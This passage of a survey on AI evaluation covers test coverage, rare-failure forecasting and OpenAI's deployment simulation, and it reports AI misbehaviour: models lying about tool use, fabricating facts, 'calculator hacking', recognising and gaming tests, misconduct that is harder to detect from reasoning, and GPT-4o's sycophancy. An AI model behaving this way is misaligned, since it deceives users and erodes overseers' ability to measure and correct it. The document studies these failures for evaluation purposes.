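Both tests have full pair coverage, but the random test is much more likely to find faults that involve three attributes. If the generator fails only on large red squares, the random test will contain about ten of them. The designed test has at most a 12% chance of containing a given combination of three values. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) makes a similar objection to a testing method that covers only pairs, since real systems typically have interactions among more than two inputs.

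The designed test also often misses intermittent faults. It contains most pairs only once, so if the generator draws one in five red squares wrongly, the test has about an 80% chance of missing the fault. Neither test covers attributes that nobody listed. A generator might draw every combination correctly in daylight and fail in every picture set at night, and the pair coverage would still be 100%.

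### Coverage of learned features

Listing attributes by hand is hard for photographs or prose. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) instead uses a VAE to find them. Its measure, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), discards test inputs that a detector flags as too unlike the training data. The VAE then encodes each remaining input as a list of numbers. IDC ignores the numbers that carry only noise and divides the range of each remaining number into intervals. Coverage is the share of feasible three-way combinations of intervals that the tests include.

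With 20 intervals per feature, any three features have 8,000 combinations of intervals. If 10,000 inputs were drawn independently, with each combination equally likely, they would cover about 71% of the combinations. Reaching 100% therefore takes a much larger test or one designed to cover them all. Dola also built CIT4DNN, a program that generates tests designed this way.

The evidence that coverage predicts faults is better for IDC than for neuron coverage. Dola compared IDC with the number of inputs that exposed faults, and with mutation scores, which measure how well tests detect deliberately altered copies of a network. Kim and colleagues describe IDC's correlation with fault detection as strong. Such correlations are hard to interpret because larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, even if coverage itself adds nothing. Dola partly addressed this by comparing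 the effect of a few inputs with new features to the effect of many inputs with familiar ones, and concluded that IDC responds more to variety than earlier measures do.

Input distribution coverage (IDC) counts only inputs that resemble the training data. *TEASMA* (2023), which describes a method for assessing tests of neural networks, treats this as an advantage because meaningless inputs can't inflate the score. But it is a limitation for developers who want to validate unfamiliar outputs, because a test can reach 100% coverage without including any.

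### When there are no real samples to compare with

Researchers often judge image generators by how close their pictures are to real ones. One such measure is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). A network converts every picture into features, and a formula measures how similar any two pictures' features are. KID is then

average similarity among generated pictures + average similarity among real pictures − 2 × average similarity between generated and real pictures.

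If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected result is zero. The better-known Fréchet Inception Distance compares the averages and the spread of the features instead.

Both measures need real pictures of whatever the user requested. In *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes evaluation circular, since generators are most useful when nobody has such pictures. Their main example is RxRx1, a collection of microscope images showing four types of cell under 1,138 treatments, each silencing a gene. A biologist might want a generator to predict the results for any of the 4,552 combinations that nobody has tested.

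They prove that, without further assumptions, no score based only on real data from the observed combinations can certify that pictures of a missing combination are right. Suppose a treatment makes three types of cell shrink, and no one has tried it on a fourth. The fourth type might shrink too, or it might swell. The existing data would be the same either way, so a picture of a shrunken cell of the fourth type would get the same score in both cases, even though it would be right in only one.

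Demirel and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker check, which they call a trust score. It is the sum of two parts:

- Realism is the Mahalanobis distance between the picture's features and the average of all real pictures.
- Faithfulness compares the picture with each requested attribute separately. For cell type, it takes the distance to the average picture of the requested type and subtracts the distance to the nearest other type. If these distances are 4 and 9, the margin is −5, which favours the requested type. The method does the same for the treatment and averages the results.

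Each part is scaled by its usual values in real pictures, and lower scores are better. The system accepts a picture if it scores better than the worst 5% of real ones.

The theory behind the second part requires data in which each attribute varies while the others stay fixed. Demirel and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces met this requirement. They used four attributes (male, smiling, blond hair and glasses) and trained on five of the 16 combinations: none of the four, and each one alone. They then requested images of all 16 combinations.

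The evaluation of the score measured how much further generated pictures were from held-out real pictures than other real pictures were. For faces, the system accepted 55% to 59% of the generated pictures, and this excess distance was 39% to 44% smaller for accepted pictures than for a random selection of generated ones. For cells, it accepted only 4% to 6%, and the excess was 39% to 42% smaller. In the standard model, for example, the excess fell from 0.323 to 0.196, so even the accepted pictures were noticeably different from real ones.

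A separate test used measurements of cell shape and texture that biologists can interpret. For combinations missing from training, selecting pictures by trust score removed 18% to 29% of the excess distance from real cells. The score is therefore useful for choosing which predictions to test in the laboratory first.

It checks the two attributes separately, so it can't detect an unexpected interaction between them. In the example of the cells that might swell, a correct picture of a swollen cell could score worse than a wrong picture of a shrunken one.

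Demirel and colleagues also needed real pictures of the missing combinations to find out whether the score worked. One variant calculated the score from the generator's internal features before the picture was complete. It reduced the excess distance by about 31% for faces, but for cells, the accepted pictures were 63% and 92% further from real ones than a random selection in the two models tested. A developer with no real pictures could not have noticed this. A convincing replication would score pictures of treatments that nobody has tried, fix the cutoff in advance, and then run the experiments.

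### Simulated games that pass a random check

Generated programs raise a related problem, because developers can check them against reality only in the situations they sample. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied programs that simulate games. A language model reads a game's rules and records of random play, then writes a program that predicts the result of each move. A planner uses the program to try out many continuations and choose a move. The program passes the usual check if it correctly predicts the result of every move in the random games.

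This check worked well on small games with complete rules. Every program that passed was right, or very nearly so, in the positions that the planner reached. Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions in noughts and crosses and found no error that could affect play.

The failure appeared in a chess-like game on a five-by-five board. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, but the written rules given to the language model did not include it. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), but about half of the games between competent planners.

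There is about a 36% chance that this rule decides none of 40 random games. In an experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the check, all with samples in which the missing rule never decided a game. The ten programs whose samples included a game decided by that rule all failed.

| Simulator used by the planner | Programs that passed | Score against a planner with the true rules |
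|---|---|---|
| Written from incomplete rules | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |
| Written from complete rules | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |

Two planners with the true rules would score about 50% each. Some of the loss in the first row may come from other mistakes in the programs, so Aguilar Martín also compared two handwritten simulators that differed only in the missing rule. Over 4,800 games, the planner without the rule scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for one that had it. The incomplete simulator was still correct on at least 98% of the positions the planner considered because the rule affected few of them, but those few often decided the game.

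Giving the language models more examples of play did not lead them to infer the missing rule. Checking a different kind of game helped much more. Aguilar Martín designed a small game to test this, with a handwritten simulator that misrepresented hidden information. A check on 2,000 random games found no errors in 8,156 comparisons, but the simulator then lost every game. Replacing one random game with one played by a trusted planner exposed four errors, and the check rejected the simulator. This fix requires a planner that already has the true rules, and developers may not have one for a real environment.

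### Why optimisation makes a rare fault common

If a check of random games finds no errors, it puts an upper bound on how often the simulator is wrong in random play, much like the 3/*n* bound, but a planner doesn't play at random. In the chess-like game, competent players avoided quick losses, so 43% of their games reached the move limit, compared with 3% of random games. Competent play made the situations covered by the missing rule about 20 times as common.

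A planner can also select for faults directly, because it chooses the plan with the best predicted result and so favours any plan that the simulator overrates. Suppose one plan in 1,000 involves a fault that makes it look better than every sound plan. A planner that compares 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one such plan, and will then choose it. With 5,000 plans, the chance is over 99%. The planner avoids faults that make a plan look worse.

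Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, tested this with simulated physical systems. In one, a cart starts near position 0 and can earn a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large reward. Random movements rarely reach a distant wall. With the wall at position 10, only 0.24% of random runs touched it, so a check of 100 runs would miss it 79% of the time. A planner whose simulator lacked the wall drove the cart into it in every run and stayed there, losing essentially all the reward it could have earned. In a two-dimensional version with hidden patches that stop movement, a planner whose simulator lacked the patches did worse than random movement in all 100 paired comparisons.

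More sampling helped only for some faults. When the samples for the cart and a similar pendulum included contact with the barrier, GPT-5 models wrote exactly the right rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For two-dimensional regions, none of 156 attempts produced the right rule, even though in one version of the experiment a simple curve-fitting program could locate the region from every sample. Aguilar Martín also calculated where the random check would be certain to detect an error as large as the missing wall, assuming that a simulator's predictions change gradually. Only about 2% of the misled planner's queries fell where detection was certain.

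The same reasoning applies when a developer generates many drafts and releases the one with the highest grade. If one draft in 1,000 is invalid but gets a higher grade from the grading model than any valid draft could, choosing the best of 100 drafts raises the rate of these failures from 0.1% to about 10%. Developers therefore need to test the selected outputs, because a random sample of drafts would greatly understate the risk.

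Both of Aguilar Martín's papers are recent single-author preprints. Aguilar Martín designed the missing rules to be rare in random play but important in skilled play. The papers show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. An independent team could replicate them with existing simulators, newer language models and rules that the models left out by accident. The team would need to choose the planner and the number of sampled games in advance, and report how many accepted programs fail in use.

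### False passes in mathematics

A check can also pass an incomplete answer when every value it examines is right. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a problem that asks for every value of *a* for which a function's maximum between 0 and 2 is 3. The right answers are 0 and 2, but the language model proposed only 2. The checking program substituted 2 into the problem and passed the answer because 2 worked, but it could not detect that 0 was missing.

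Yin distinguishes correctness, which means that every proposed answer works, from completeness, which means that no other answer works. Testing individual values can establish correctness for those values, but it can't establish completeness. It can also miss a gap in a range. If a model's answer is every number from 0 to 1, testing 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 won't reveal that numbers between 0.3 and 0.4 fail.

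Yin found three false passes in a run of 20 problems. In all three, the checking program had not sampled the missing answer or the gap. The program had passed all 42 of its unit tests, so the problem was probably the choice of values to check, not the arithmetic. For some problems, such as polynomial equations of low degree, a better method is to find all the solutions with an algebra program and have the checker compare them with the proposed set. Like a formal proof, this covers the values nobody tried, provided that someone has stated the right equation.

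The checks did not improve the results overall. The language model alone solved all 20 problems in each of three runs, which left no room for improvement. The system that divided each problem into parts and checked them solved 16, 15 and 13. Yin attributes most of this variation to how the model divided the problems. The checks sometimes caught real errors, including a final answer that gave a range of −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

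This is also a single-author preprint, and Yin built the system it tests. Three false passes in 20 problems are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%. A useful replication would have several hundred problems, chosen before anyone sees the results and hard enough that the model alone often fails. Many of the problems should have more than one solution, and the replication should report the share of accepted answers that are incomplete, because users of the checker need that figure.

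## Forecasts of failure rates, compared with later observations

A developer who estimates a model's failure rate before release can compare the estimate with the rate observed afterwards. The comparison tests the whole estimation procedure, including the choice of prompts and the realism of the test. OpenAI has made such comparisons for three of its models, covering failures common enough to appear in a large sample. For rarer failures, researchers have tried extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure, and sampling from a model that fails more often.

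### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test with one reply per prompt records only whether that reply passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that each prompt produces a failure. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 replies would almost certainly pass a one-reply test. But if a small test set contains a few such prompts, a much larger set will probably contain some that fail far more often.

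The method has three steps:

1. Convert each prompt's failure probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
3. To forecast the worst of *n* future prompts, extend the line to a share of 1/*n* and convert the score back into a probability.

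The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each fail at least once in 1,000 replies, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 100. The natural logarithm of the failure probability goes from −6.9 to −4.6, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

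Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 requests for each. From at most 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%.

The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk before a release is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

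Small risks can also add up across many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 prompts with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each prompt from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

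The forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set. Popular models receive billions of prompts each day, at least six orders of magnitude more than a test set of 1,000, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when users start asking for different things.

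The method also depends on the probability of failure rising gradually across prompts. In the earlier worked example, the generator always failed on one picture in a million and drew all the others correctly. The ten riskiest prompts in a test would almost certainly have failure probabilities near zero, and a line fitted to them would not predict the failure.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

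Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model that fails more often than the generator, then corrects for the difference. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that the generator gives to output *x*, and *u*(*x*) the probability that the second model gives to it. The oracle's label *h*(*x*) is 1 if the output is invalid and 0 if it is valid. With *k* outputs from the second model, the estimate is

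failure rate ≈ (1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *g*(*x*)/*u*(*x*) over the *k* outputs.

Suppose the generator fails once in 10,000 outputs, the second model fails once in ten, and every failure is 1,000 times as likely under the second model. A sample of 500 outputs from the second model will contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the generator itself would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. In practice, the reduction in sample size is smaller because the weights vary from one failure to the next.

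*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had already set out the general problem of estimating probabilities too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often random inputs would make a model output a particular token. They found the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

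Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the models' internal activations, which did less well but still beat ordinary sampling. In one version, they split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Unlike importance sampling, this method can give an estimate without finding any input that causes the failure. But it assumes that the two parts are independent, so it could miss failures that arise from an interaction between them.

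In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model's replies to a fixed input are harmful, whereas Wu and Hilton varied the input. They used importance sampling, drawing replies from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and compared the estimates with the rates observed in 10,000 ordinary replies to each request. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

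A short test missed most of the requests that could produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 ordinary replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only for requests that produced a failure in the ordinary sample. They also report some estimates below one in a billion, which a sample of 10,000 can't confirm. An estimate may be too low if the original model produces a kind of failure that the altered copy rarely produces, because a small sample will probably miss it. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful replies.

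Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed the estimated rate of harmful replies. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from less than one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording therefore does not show that harmful replies will be rare when the same request is worded differently.

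To predict the risk from new requests, Angell and colleagues estimated failure rates for a random 30% of the rephrased requests and used those rates to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but nearly every request in the 70% had a rephrased version in the 30%. A harder test would keep all versions of a request in the same group.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

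Deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in detail in June 2026, deals with more common failures and takes its prompts from real users. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
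4. Fix the instructions for a set of grading models, and use them to count each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with that label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Freezing the graders prevents developers from changing the definition of a failure once they know the results. But the comparison then can't reveal failures that the graders miss both before and after release.

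Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), other companies' software that uses the models, and conversations with attached files.

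The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hateful or sexual material, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use.

### How close the forecasts came

The 20 categories and three new models produced 60 forecasts to check. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

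These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 would have done about as well. Based on the published rates for the 20 categories, its correlation with the observed rates is about 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Both forecasts have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

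The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
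| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed. It also forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but that rate rose by a fifth.

The test Williams and colleagues had planned compared the simulation with the assumption of no change, using a score that measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (*p* = 0.66). A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate that average, and the simulation would have done better on average if fabricated facts alone were left out. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had the smaller error in 8 of those 11 categories,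 compared with 3 of the 9 where rates had changed less.

The simulation was also compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. This test covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly forecast the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts seven (54%).

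Three of the six errors made with the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no direction, which Williams and colleagues counted as an error. Excluding these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still deserves credit for getting the extremism cases right, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse.

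Before release, a developer can identify large changes in failure rates only from the forecast. The published rates for the nine content categories include 12 cases in which the forecast predicted a change by a factor of 1.5, and it got the direction right in 10 of them. The direction of a large predicted change is therefore probably right, though 12 cases are too few to say how often.

Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13).

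The April forecasts beat the difficult prompts with a *p*-value of 0.006, which rose to 0.047 after the team corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation. An independent replication would be more convincing, especially if the developer settled the whole procedure before release.

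### Calculator hacking

A behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new kind of misconduct in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

In a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, the team's automated audit would have detected calculator hacking beforehand. This is encouraging for outputs beyond earlier tests, because the old conversations brought out a behaviour that the old model did not have. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit.

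For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change in the rate would have given a forecast of 11.0, about a third of the real rate. An underestimate as large as the simulation's also makes new behaviour harder to find. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 replies would have contained only about three cases, instead of the 70 expected at the real rate.

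To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates must come mainly from the simulation. To isolate the effect of changes in what users asked, they also compared the model's simulated replies to old and new conversations. The largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

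Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem with the forecasts was software that generated replies differently from the live service, which they have since fixed. Changes in what users asked mattered less, but they studied this only across successive versions of one product over a few months. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week during a single model's release. For the typical category of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted its system during those weeks. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend using the most recent conversations.

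### Simulating tools

Tools make realistic simulation harder. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on things outside the conversation. Developers could connect the new model to the live systems, but it might cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to imitate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The imitator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, they gave another model a real and a simulated version of the same task and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them,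 where random guessing would give 50%.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this setting, its misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones. This shows that the setting is realistic for a model that behaves much like the original. A new model may take very different steps in a task, which would make the original conversation less useful to the imitator.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

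A forecast can also fail because the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed its conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real use or a test. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good conduct, and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the reply).

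| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of conduct | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (tests of conduct only) |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The separate copy judged 5.1% of them to be tests, according to OpenAI. It usually recognised traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

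In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own earlier use. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The experiment does not show how often that happens.

Unexpected events may also make a model suspicious. One commenter on a forum version of the work by Williams and colleagues mentions tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them. Both also occur in real use, so a model's suspicion does not always mean that the simulation is unrealistic.

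### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which would misbehave more.

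*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its real-world rate. Conversations from before the model existed could therefore reveal a new behavior.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour as for the other kinds. Larger errors are plausible, since these six mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, and most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. But the factor of 37 is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they give for all kinds of misbehaviour, unless they calculated the two averages differently.

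### Where the 0.003% threshold comes from

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct in more than about 0.003% of its replies. Their audit of real conversations after release found none. The threshold depends on four choices:

- The sample contains about 700,000 real conversations.
- The audit always recognises a new kind of misconduct that appears at least ten times.
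- There are at most ten new kinds.
- The chance of missing any kind above the threshold is at most 5%, or 0.5% for each of the ten.

A behaviour that should appear 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer. Twenty in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000, which matches the published figure.

The 3/*n* bound for a sample of this size would be about 0.0004%, nearly seven times lower, because the bound covers only one kind of failure and assumes that the oracle recognises a failure the first time it appears. Auditors looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described will probably need several examples to recognise it.

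The threshold depends most on the assumption about the audit. If the audit needs 20 appearances to detect a new behaviour instead of ten, the threshold rises to about 0.0048%. Allowing for 100 new kinds of behaviour instead of ten raises it only to about 0.0034%. The discovery of calculator hacking is some evidence that the audit works, but it can't show that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears ten times.

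The figure of 0.003% also describes the audit after release. For a simulation of 200,000 conversations before release, the same calculation gives 0.01%, or one reply in 10,000, but only if the simulation reproduces the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll also mention 0.003%, but theirs is the 3/*n* bound for 100,000 WildChat conversations. OpenAI says in its shorter account that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no cases.

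### What old conversations cannot show

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case, and an audit may need ten cases. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 of these failures a day.

They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling. Developers would need some idea of which conversations are risky, and the method would not help with failures that no old conversation can cause.

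Forecasts made by replaying old conversations can miss failures that come from new tools and new uses. Suppose a new model is the first that can send emails, and 2% of its users' requests involve sending one. Few people asked the old model to send emails, so the simulation would contain almost no such requests. The new model could mishandle every email request, for a failure rate of 2%, and the forecast would still be close to zero. This is the same problem as any shift between test and deployment prompts, and replaying more old conversations doesn't solve it.

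The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

OpenAI has also used the method for models after GPT-5.4. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimated rates of disallowed content by having the model answer recent GPT-5.4 conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

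Some of the graders need to read a model's written reasoning, for example to label a claim as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model does not believe it. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that misconduct is harder to detect from Astra's reasoning and actions than from Sol's. Fewer flags could therefore partly mean that the graders recognise less of Astra's misconduct. Comparing the forecast with later use would not show whether this had happened, because the same graders would label both.

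## Case reports: checks before release and what happened afterwards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected until after release. The report adds that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

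Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may occur in the meantime. Accounts of individual releases are some of the earliest evidence they get.

One well-documented failure disproves the claim that no invalid output can occur, and it may help explain why a check missed the problem. But it does not show how often such failures happen, because people report failures more readily than uneventful releases. Suppose companies release 200 updates, ten of which have a serious fault, and accounts are published of eight of the faulty updates but only two of the other 190. Then 80% of the published accounts describe a serious fault, although only 5% of the updates had one. Case reports can also make failures look rarer than they are, because unnoticed faults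 go unreported.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the release.

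| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
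| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it had not made their work part of the release process.

A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have shown more precisely that users liked the model. The problem was also probably common enough for a small test to detect. If the update had made even one reply in 20 clearly sycophantic, someone checking 60 replies for sycophancy would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

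The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The trial used the same kind of ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would tend to do well in it.

OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The more important gap in the checks was that OpenAI tested the combined model before release but didn't measure sycophancy. Testing each change separately was a lesser gap, since it can't reveal an effect that appears only in combination. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the company describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

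The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI considered delaying the release because of their subjective impressions, but went ahead because the users in the trial had responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision.

Hindsight can easily lead us to give the testers too much credit. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones would make them uneasy, so only 23% of the updates that worried them would be faulty. Their unease could still justify a short delay for further tests. To find out how much weight the testers' impressions deserve, OpenAI would need to record those impressions for every update, including the updates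 that cause no trouble.

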